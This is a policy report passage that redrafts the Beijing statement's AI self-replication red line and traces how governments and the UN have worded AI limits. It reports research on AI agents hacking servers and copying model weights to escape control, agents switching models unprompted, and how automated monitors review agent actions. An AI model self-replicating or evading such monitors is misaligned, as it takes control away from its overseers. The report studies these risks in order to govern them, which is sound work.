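Under this clause, an intelligence service could still break into a network if an officer ordered it, but could not release an AI agent that chose its own targets. Governments would give up less than under a ban on all AI-assisted hacking, so they would have less reason to demand an exemption. They would still argue about how specific an order has to be, and few would let foreign inspectors into a military data centre to check compliance. If a major power refused to join without an exemption, the drafter could limit the exemption to testing, require a named minister to approve each use and make the government report the number of approvals every year.

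## One line redrafted, from statement to treaty clause

The replication line in the Beijing statement is worth redrafting because AI systems have come much closer to crossing it since the scientists signed in March 2024. Under it, a system must not "be able to" copy or improve itself unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends this to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The three redrafts below, for a political declaration, a treaty and a national regulator, are illustrations written for this report, and no government or campaign has proposed them.

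Even specialists such as Field and colleagues, whose interview questions included the line, shorten it when they quote it in their introduction: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Their version omits "be able to" and "and assistance", the words that are hardest for a drafter to handle.

### Copying and improving

Copying is fairly easy to prove, because an investigator who finds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on an unexpected computer can compare them with the original. Improvement is a matter of degree, and an evaluator has to choose which abilities to measure before and after. A drafter should therefore define copying and improvement separately.

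"Copy" can mean more than one thing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines self-replication as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software that runs them. But many models stay on their developer's servers, and customers reach them over the internet. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) explains that an agent built on such a model can multiply by copying only its own small program and settings. The developer can stop all those copies by cutting off their access to the model. It can't do this once a full set of weights is on a stranger's computer, so the drafts below focus on weights.

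An agent can "improve itself" by training a new model, switching to a stronger existing one or keeping better notes. The testing lab Irregular has already found agents changing their underlying model without human instruction, according to Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. Whether that counts as self-improvement depends on whether "itself" means the model or the whole product. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues draws a clearer line by defining a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. Training a successor meets that definition, while switching models and taking notes do not.

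### Has a system already crossed the line?

On a literal reading of "able to", the answer is probably yes. RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 20 tests of the skills that self-replication requires, such as buying computing power and passing identity checks for financial services. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

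AISI cautions that models are "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests are simplified, and the models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. A real escape needs every step to work. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.6⁴). The Beijing line doesn't specify whether 13 per cent counts as "able".

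Palisade Research has since demonstrated the whole sequence in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), it tested three versions of Qwen, a model family whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Each version broke into a vulnerable server, copied its weights and software there and started a replica that attacked another target. One agent spread through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful hop, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. But the researchers had instructed the agents to replicate, told them which machines to attack and given those machines weak defences.

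In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic, succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with about 6 per cent for a Claude model from a year earlier. These results fit the red line less well, because neither model had access to its own weights and each installed Qwen instead. An agent that takes over a server and starts a different model there has not copied itself, though the distinction would matter little to the server's owner.

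In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that small models could carry out the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the sequence, and that Anthropic thought they might be only months from doing so.

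An official who applied the Beijing line literally would have to treat some freely available models as having already crossed it, even though AISI's caveat suggests that a real-world escape was unlikely when it reported. The line also doesn't specify whose approval counts. A defender of the wording could argue that Palisade's experiment didn't cross the line because its researchers approved and assisted the copying, but a criminal who told an agent to spread would be giving explicit human approval too.

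### What counts as "assistance"

The word "and" means that a system needs both approval and assistance. Suppose a company lets an agent start extra copies of a model whenever customer traffic rises, a task from an experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The company has approved the copies, but nobody helps make them, so a strict reading of the line forbids this routine engineering.

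"Assistance" is harder still to apply to improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being added to the company's codebase. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

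These figures are the company's own. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. To calculate the 26 per cent, it compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude then studied how the company did them, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An outside evaluator might have rated the same work differently.

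Hardly any developer could cross the line if setting a goal and supplying the chips count as assistance. But if assistance means doing a substantial share of the work, some of Anthropic's research may already be done without it. In one project, agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. That project did not build a successor to Claude, but one that did could divide the work the same way, and two competent officials could disagree about whether the people had assisted.

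Requiring human approval for every step would not help. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. If a person spent ten seconds on each decision, checking a billion would take 2.8 million hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 17,000 people. Instead, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people receive about 50 of them. A workable rule has to identify the few decisions that a person must make.

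### A paragraph for a political declaration

> We affirm that people must keep control over the copying and training of advanced AI systems. We will work to ensure that no such system copies itself to another computer, or trains a successor of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval.

The paragraph makes governments the subject and gives copying and training separate verbs. Omitting "able to" makes it a line on behaviour rather than capability, so governments could sign it without first deciding whether existing models are in breach. When AISI published its results, there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Omitting "assistance" avoids an argument about how much of the work Anthropic's staff still do.

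The tradeoff is that officials have no basis for acting before a system escapes. "Work to ensure" requires only effort, and "advanced" is undefined. One email from a junior employee could count as explicit approval for 10,000 copies.

The United States would probably object to "ensure", because it implies regulation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. American negotiators might accept "encourage developers to prevent" instead. Finland and Norway, which want mandatory testing, might object that "work to" is too weak. These objections, like those to the other two drafts, are inferences from what governments have said or done elsewhere.

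### A treaty article

> 1. In this Article:
>    - (a) "self-replication" means that an AI system copies its model weights to another computer without approval;
>    - (b) "autonomous succession" means that one or more AI systems train a model of similar or greater ability without approval;
>    - (c) "approval" means the prior written decision of a person who lawfully controls the AI system and the computers concerned and can stop the act. It must specify the training run or, for copying, the computers and the maximum number of copies.
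> 2. Each State Party undertakes never to use an AI system for self-replication or autonomous succession, and never to permit either under its jurisdiction.
> 3. Each State Party shall prohibit any natural or legal person under its jurisdiction from supplying or running an AI system without reasonable measures to prevent both acts, and shall punish breaches with criminal penalties.
> 4. Each State Party shall designate an authority to enforce this Article and to report every known case to the other Parties.

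Like the chemical weapons treaty, the article binds states first and then requires them to bind companies. Its definition of approval fixes several of the faults in the Beijing line. It lets a company approve up to 500 copies on its own servers in advance, so the company can keep responding automatically to customer traffic, but it does not let a criminal approve copies on other people's computers.

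The definition of self-replication covers copies on the developer's own machines as well as on outside ones. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely where the equipment for running powerful models already exists, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

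The precise wording leaves gaps. A Claude agent that breaks into a server and installs Qwen, as in Palisade's experiment, falls outside both definitions because it neither copies its own weights nor trains a model. Changing "its model weights" to "any model weights" would close that gap, but a programmer would then need to write an approval each time a coding agent installed a small speech-recognition model. The agents that Irregular saw switching models also fall outside the article. The article still has no measure of "similar or greater ability", and each national authority would decide what counts as "reasonable measures".

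Russia and the United States might object to "lawfully". An army that wanted an AI agent to spread through an enemy's network would not lawfully control the computers, so no officer could approve the copies. China might object to "supplying", because Alibaba cannot recall or update a model that people have already downloaded. Limiting the duty to whoever runs the system would meet that objection, but it would leave users to prevent an escape, and they may have neither the skill nor the money to do so. The United States would probably also resist "permit", because it makes a government answerable for what it allows its companies to do.

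### A regulator's rule

> 1. A developer shall not put an AI agent to work, inside or outside the company, until it passes this test. Evaluators shall place the agent in a sealed copy of the developer's network, with access to its own weights, and set it 3,000 tasks that do not call for copying them. In some of the tasks, evaluators shall let the agent learn that its operator plans to shut it down. The agent fails if it copies its weights to an unapproved computer even once.
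> 2. A developer shall not start or continue a training run above 10²⁵ operations unless a named employee has read the latest test results and approved the next stage in writing. An AI system may not give this approval. The authority shall define the stages.
> 3. A developer that discovers an unapproved copy of its weights shall stop the agent that made it and inform the authority within 24 hours. It may restart the agent only with the authority's permission.
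> 4. Every three months, a developer shall report to the authority the share of its AI research that its AI systems lead or carry out alone, with the records behind the figure.

The test measures what an agent does unprompted, whereas Palisade measured what it could do when instructed. If the test measured ability instead, the Qwen models would have failed it outright. The shutdown tasks resemble an experiment in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, in which an agent saw the number of its replicas falling and the researchers checked whether it created a new one.

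The words "inside or outside the company" cover a developer that never releases its best model. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Almost all of the 25 favoured transparency, which the quarterly reports give the authority. Claude's rise from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent took six months, so a yearly report could have missed most of it. With the underlying records, officials could rate a sample of the work themselves instead of relying on the company's own model.

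The regulator could instead forbid fully autonomous AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes this as level AL5 on the scale Anthropic uses, at which a system finds a problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. This ban would be shorter, but a developer could avoid it by having somebody click "approve" once at the end. The staged approvals in paragraph 2 are harder to reduce to a formality, though a tired employee could still sign without reading much.

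This rule no longer includes the word "never". Passing all 3,000 tasks shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that an agent's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If a developer gave one such task to each of 30,000 agents, as many as 30 could copy themselves without contradicting that result. The rule also does not cover military laboratories unless the regulator has authority over the armed forces.

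A country can adopt the rule on its own, so foreign objections would matter only if a treaty made it the common standard. The United States would then probably object to "inside", because it would require government tests of models that a company has not yet offered to anyone. China might object to "records" if foreign inspectors could read them. Britain already has an institute that could run the test, but it would need a new law before an authority could refuse "permission" to restart an agent.

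### Two cases

In a hypothetical escape, a developer is using a coding agent that has passed the regulator's test. The agent rents a server in another country and copies its weights there without permission. An engineer discovers the copy nine hours later, stops the agent and informs the authority the same evening.

In a hypothetical case, a research director approves a training run in writing, with a goal and a budget. Over ten weeks, a fleet of 20,000 AI agents writes the code, chooses the data and trains a model more capable than the agents themselves, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Monitors check every action. An automated reviewer examines the results at each stage and lets the run continue. The director reads a weekly summary and can stop the run at any time.

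| Text | Escaped copy | Supervised fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing line | Crossed | Unclear, because of "assistance" |
| Political declaration | Crossed, but the text binds no company | Not crossed |
| Treaty article | Self-replication; the developer is liable if its precautions were unreasonable | Lawful |
| Regulator's rule | No breach by the developer, but the agent stays off until the authority agrees | Breach at the first automated approval |

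The treaty article treats the escape more strictly than the regulator's rule does. Under the article, a prosecutor could ask why the agent was free to spend money and send large files abroad, and could charge the developer even though it had passed every test and complied with the regulator's rule. If the engineer had waited two days to report the copy, the developer would have breached the regulator's rule, but the verdict under the article would be the same.

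The fleet has the opposite result, satisfying the article but breaking the regulator's rule. The article accepts a single written decision by somebody who can stop the run, and the director made one. The regulator's rule requires an employee to read the results before each stage, which the company left to software. If the authority had defined ten stages, the company could have complied with about one careful review a week, which is little work in a ten-week project. A country could join the treaty and use the regulator's rule as part of its national implementation. Its developers would then have to follow the procedure and could still be prosecuted for careless escapes.

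### The Global Call's examples

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* contains its own version of the Beijing line. It would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. This version is better drafted because it names the acts a government would forbid and leaves out "assistance". But the organisers list it under AI behaviours, although the words "capable of" make it a limit on capability.

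Read strictly, that wording could forbid the systems in both cases. The escaped agent was capable of replicating without authorisation. The fleet had authorisation, but it could presumably have trained the successor without authorisation if the controls had failed. The ban on "development" is also a problem, because a developer may not learn what a model can do until after building and testing it, when the developer would already be in breach. The treaty article would permit the fleet, and the regulator's rule would require the company to change only how it approves each stage.

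Elsewhere on the same page, the organisers describe the Beijing line as a restriction on systems that can replicate or evolve "without human oversight". Oversight is a weaker condition than authorisation. The fleet would probably be allowed under this wording, because monitors checked its actions and the director could stop it. A government could therefore ban or allow the same project depending on which part of the campaign's page it copied.

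The campaign's termination principle separates the cases more clearly. It would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control. The director can switch off the fleet, but the developer of the escaped agent needs help from a server company abroad. Negotiators could add this principle to the treaty article as a separate duty, but they would have to replace "immediately" with a time limit. They would also have to decide whether the limit starts when the system escapes or when somebody notices, which were nine hours apart in the hypothetical escape.

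## Which wordings governments have taken up

Governments have accepted several limits on AI since 2024, but they have seldom called them red lines. Campaigners and UN officials use that phrase, while governments have written of "human control", "thresholds" and "prohibited practices". The phrase may deter governments, or they may accept the limits that require them to give up little and choose a name afterwards.

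### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a joint text, but each government included the commitment in its own published account of the meeting. The Global Call has a similar limit among its ten examples, but that campaign began ten months after the meeting. The presidents' commitment has no legal force, so it belongs on the second rung of the ladder, with political declarations.

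The limit clearly covers both states, because each president was speaking for his own. It includes no test for a breach, and neither government can inspect the other's command system. The verb "maintain" made the promise easier to give, since it describes what both countries already claimed to do.

The diplomats could also draw on a 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording is narrower. Suppose an AI system warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a particular strike, and the president approves it two minutes later. The country has kept the Lima promise because a person made the decision. Under the 2022 wording, people would also have had to control the warning and the recommendation.

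The United States included the broader wording in the first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but removed it before dozens of countries endorsed a revised version that November. In December 2024, Congress put a related policy into the annual defence act, stating that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when officials carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This provision is domestic law, the fifth rung, but it only states a policy and carries no penalty.

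Biden and Xi gave up little in Lima when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No leader wants a machine to make that decision, and each had reason to welcome the other's promise. But the narrow wording also let both countries keep AI in their warning systems, and a broader text that ruled this out might have failed. Either the leaders' shared interest or the narrow wording could therefore explain the agreement.

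### Four limits in one speech

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Global Call's organisers had hoped that the meeting would produce red lines. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed four kinds of limit in his opening speech and gave each a different name, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*).

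| Subject | What Guterres called for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | "Red lines" on loss of dignity and entrenched discrimination, with people making the high-stakes decisions | Nobody named |
| The most advanced AI systems | "Common baselines" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks | Countries |
| Children | An AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules | Companies |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban under international law | States |

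Guterres applied the term "red lines" to human rights, on which governments already have treaties to cite. His most specific red line was that in justice, healthcare and policing, machines may inform a decision but "humans must decide and answer". The presidents in Lima had made the same distinction for nuclear weapons.

He chose a softer term for the systems that worried the scientists in Beijing. A baseline is a minimum standard, much like the Chinese "bottom line", and it can be high or low. For example, governments could agree that every developer must run the same 20 safety tests and publish the results. A model that failed all 20 would still meet that baseline if its developer published the failures.

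The child safety pledge was the best-drafted of the four limits, although Guterres did not call it a red line. Under its first rule, no company should deploy a system that children can reach unless there is "child-specific safety testing and independent oversight". The rule specifies who must comply, what they must not do and what kind of evidence is required, but someone would still have to write the tests and choose the overseer.

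Of the seven speakers at the opening ceremony, only Guterres used the phrase "red lines", while four mentioned human rights. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing statement, spoke next as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. He warned that there are no known technical guarantees that AI will follow human instructions or laws, and called for "guardrails". The panel's mandate may explain why he didn't use the phrase "red lines", since its report makes no policy recommendations.

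Reports of the speech could easily mislead readers about what Guterres had endorsed. IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings, listed his priorities as "safety; red lines; capacity; and transparency". He had discussed the most advanced AI under safety, but someone who read only the list might assume that he wanted red lines for it. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, reported that panellists at the Dialogue also linked red lines to human rights.

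### What the EU and the Group of 77 asked for

The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement on behalf of the EU and its member states, does not use the words "red line", "threshold" or "prohibition", although the EU has banned eight AI practices in law. Its closest wording is a remark that EU legislation intervenes only where a risk is "too high or unacceptable". "Unacceptable" is the usual label for the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act bans, but a delegate unfamiliar with the Act would not have learned from the statement that any bans existed.

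The EU had been similarly mild before the Dialogue. It said manipulative algorithms and AI-enabled surveillance needed dedicated attention, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. European law already prohibits some forms of both, so a government can evidently have prohibitions at home without proposing them to other countries.

The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks at the UN together with China. *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) contains none of the three terms and does not mention "human rights". The group calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and uses "capacity-building" five times. It uses "risks" once, as a verb, to warn that AI could reinforce inequality. The group wants human oversight and respect for international law, but it also asks for full respect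 for national sovereignty and "policy space", and an international prohibition would reduce both.

Uruguay's delegation read out that statement, which did not mention human rights. In its own national statement, Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, as did the EU and Australia, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The members of a large coalition have to agree on its statement, so a word that matters to one of them can easily be left out.

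A statement lasting a few minutes shows what a government wanted to emphasise that day, so leaving a word out does not prove that the government opposes the idea. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in Japan's statement either, but Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. A country with no leading developers may see little to gain from a limit on training large models, but it can gain a good deal from computing power and trained staff.

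The group's priorities matter because its members could supply the 129 votes that make up two-thirds of the UN's 193 members if they voted together. A sponsor who wanted those votes would probably do better by attaching an offer of technology or money to a red line than by choosing a gentler name.

### Baselines on the second day

The next morning, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who co-chaired the session on safety, repeated Guterres's call for common baselines for the most advanced systems. She then proposed that participants define "a shared baseline of good practice" and track progress against it, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Her baseline would measure the field's progress, so an organisation could be well below it without breaching anything, whereas Guterres's is a standard that a system must meet.

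The session was mainly about interoperability, meaning ways for countries with different AI rules to recognise one another's tests and documents. Its facilitator said harmonising laws was neither realistic nor entirely necessary. The other co-chair, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, proposed work on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and common incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue. Anyone negotiating a red line would need all three, although her proposal would not forbid anything.

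Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, explained why shared terminology would not be enough. Infosys had tried to use an AI model to match the requirements of different laws and standards, but this failed on words as common as "transparency". In his account, an international standard uses the word to mean that people can get an explanation of a model's output, while the EU's AI Act requires a company to keep logs and other evidence. The intention is broadly the same, but a company could satisfy one requirement and not the other. Governments that all endorsed "red lines" could likewise attach different requirements to the term.

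### The co-chairs' summary

Campaigners had told the co-chairs what they wanted. Before the meeting, Global Partners Digital asked them to include red lines in the official outcomes and to carry them into the work between one Dialogue and the next. Afterwards, civil-society groups listed the points that deserved a place in the summary in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. They asked for "precautionary red-line provisions" with prohibitions on five things, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*:

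- biometric mass surveillance;
- social scoring;
- manipulative design;
- AI that applies lethal force;
- AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of emerging convergence, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

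1. AI promises a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
2. Unequal access to infrastructure, data and skills determines which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. People must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

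None of the five requested prohibitions is among the four areas, which are the closest the co-chairs came to describing a common position. A mention elsewhere in the 18 pages would show only that somebody had raised the subject.

The same terms can be counted in all four texts:

| Text | "Red lines" | "Thresholds" | Bans or prohibitions | "Human rights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's opening speech | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
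| EU statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group of 77 and China statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Co-chairs' four areas of convergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The summary did include children's safety, but in weaker words. Guterres had called for a rule that no company should deploy an untested system that children can reach. The co-chairs wrote only that the protection of children "must be considered", so a company could consider it and still release an untested system.

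The forum's rules account for part of this result. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the General Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions. Participants were not negotiating a text. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, adds that including every country gives the UN legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder.

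The co-chairs could still have recorded the request without anyone's consent. The EU had asked for a summary of diverging as well as converging views, so red lines could have appeared as a proposal that some participants supported. One co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, also had reservations about strict limits. On the first day he called the risks "very real" but told reporters that governments should not "stop the innovation" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

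### From September to November

UN officials continued to use the phrase "red lines" in speeches. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "agreed red lines" among the countries that host AI companies. This was more practical than asking all 193 UN members, since a handful of governments have jurisdiction over the leading developers. On 24 November Guterres again asked for "common baselines", this time in the Security Council. Neither speech counts as uptake, because UN officials can propose wording but cannot accept it for governments.

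The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI but did not agree on a name for them. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the American account, both sides had accepted the term. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of it, which falls short of adopting it. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

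The two names could lead to different agendas. American officials could argue that a dialogue on superintelligence should leave out ordinary surveillance software, or export controls on the chips used for it. Chinese officials could argue that a dialogue on AI covers both. The two governments still announced the talks despite the disagreement, and each can use its own name for them until they have to write a joint text.

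By late November, governments were not close to the international agreement that the Global Call wanted by the end of 2026. The Geneva meeting had produced no red lines. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In Barbados, Guterres had given governments another year. The closest governments came to opening negotiations was the November mandate on autonomous weapons.

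The 2027 Dialogue may do more than the first. The Center on International Cooperation expects the Dialogue's co-chairs to work towards "common understandings" on priority subjects. One co-chair is South Korea's UN ambassador, whose country hosted the 2024 ministerial meeting that settled on "thresholds". He could offer that wording as a starting point.

### Where the words stand on the ladder

| Text | Wording of the limit | Rung |
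|---|---|---|
| Guterres's speech, July 2026 | "Red lines" for human rights, "common baselines" for advanced AI | None, because he does not speak for a government |
| Geneva co-chairs' summary, September 2026 | Human rights and child protection "must be considered" | 1, but without a limit |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 2 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Thresholds", still to be identified | 2 |
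| Finnish and Norwegian declaration, September 2026 | Capability thresholds, still to be defined | 2 |
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | "Cease the use" of systems that cannot comply with human rights law | 3 |
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, 2024 | "Prohibited" practices | 5 |

No text is on the fourth rung, because the Council of Europe's convention on AI is not yet in force and contains no ban of its own. Five of the seven texts are on the second rung or higher, and none of those five limits is called a "red line".

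### Did the words make the difference?

Diplomacy rarely offers a clean test of whether changing only the wording changes uptake, but a few of these cases come close. Most of them suggest that wording follows from interests and alliances. The same Uruguayan delegation used different words on the same subject when it spoke for a different group. The United States and China reached an agreement under two names.

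American policy also changed while the UN's vocabulary stayed the same. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's AI resolution in 2024, but by September 2026 Trump was denouncing global control of AI there. The change of administration explains this better than any drafting choice. The new administration has still been willing to accept a forum for discussion, and in August 2025 it let the Assembly establish the Global Dialogue by consensus.

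Children's safety won support under almost any wording, because hardly any government wants to oppose it. Guterres proposed a pledge, the EU spoke of safeguarding children's rights, and the Geneva co-chairs found convergence on protecting children from harm. At a summit in France the same summer, commitments on children included "safety-by-design" and coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The wording still determines whether a company has to test a product or only has to consider children.

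The best evidence that wording matters is the late switch from "negotiate" to "elaborate" at the November conference on autonomous weapons. Without it, governments might not have agreed on any mandate. But the new word also promised less, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of the weaker commitment. The comparison between Beijing's red lines and Seoul's thresholds has the same problem, since ministers may have preferred the lighter duty rather than the milder word.

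Campaigners also tend to call a limit a red line when it is hard to win, so the name may seem to hurt a proposal's chances more than it does. Suppose governments accept eight out of ten easy limits and one out of ten hard ones, regardless of the name. Campaigners propose ten "red lines", nine hard and one easy, and ten "safeguards", nine easy and one hard. On average, governments will accept 1.7 of the red lines (9 × 0.1 + 0.8) and 7.3 of the safeguards (9 × 0.8 + 0.1). An observer might blame the name for the difference, even though it had no effect.

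The record is also incomplete, because published texts omit any red line that a ministry crossed out in the first draft. Successive drafts would be much better evidence, especially if they showed a delegation objecting to one word and then accepting a synonym that imposed the same duty. The Geneva Dialogue produced no such drafts because it had no negotiated text.

Governments' interests can also change suddenly, and wording that has attracted little attention may then become useful. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how states should report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 made governments want a binding treaty, and they adopted a convention on early notification that September. Negotiators finished it in five months partly because they could draw on the guidelines. A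 well-drafted AI limit that governments ignore in 2026 could be useful in the same way after a serious incident.
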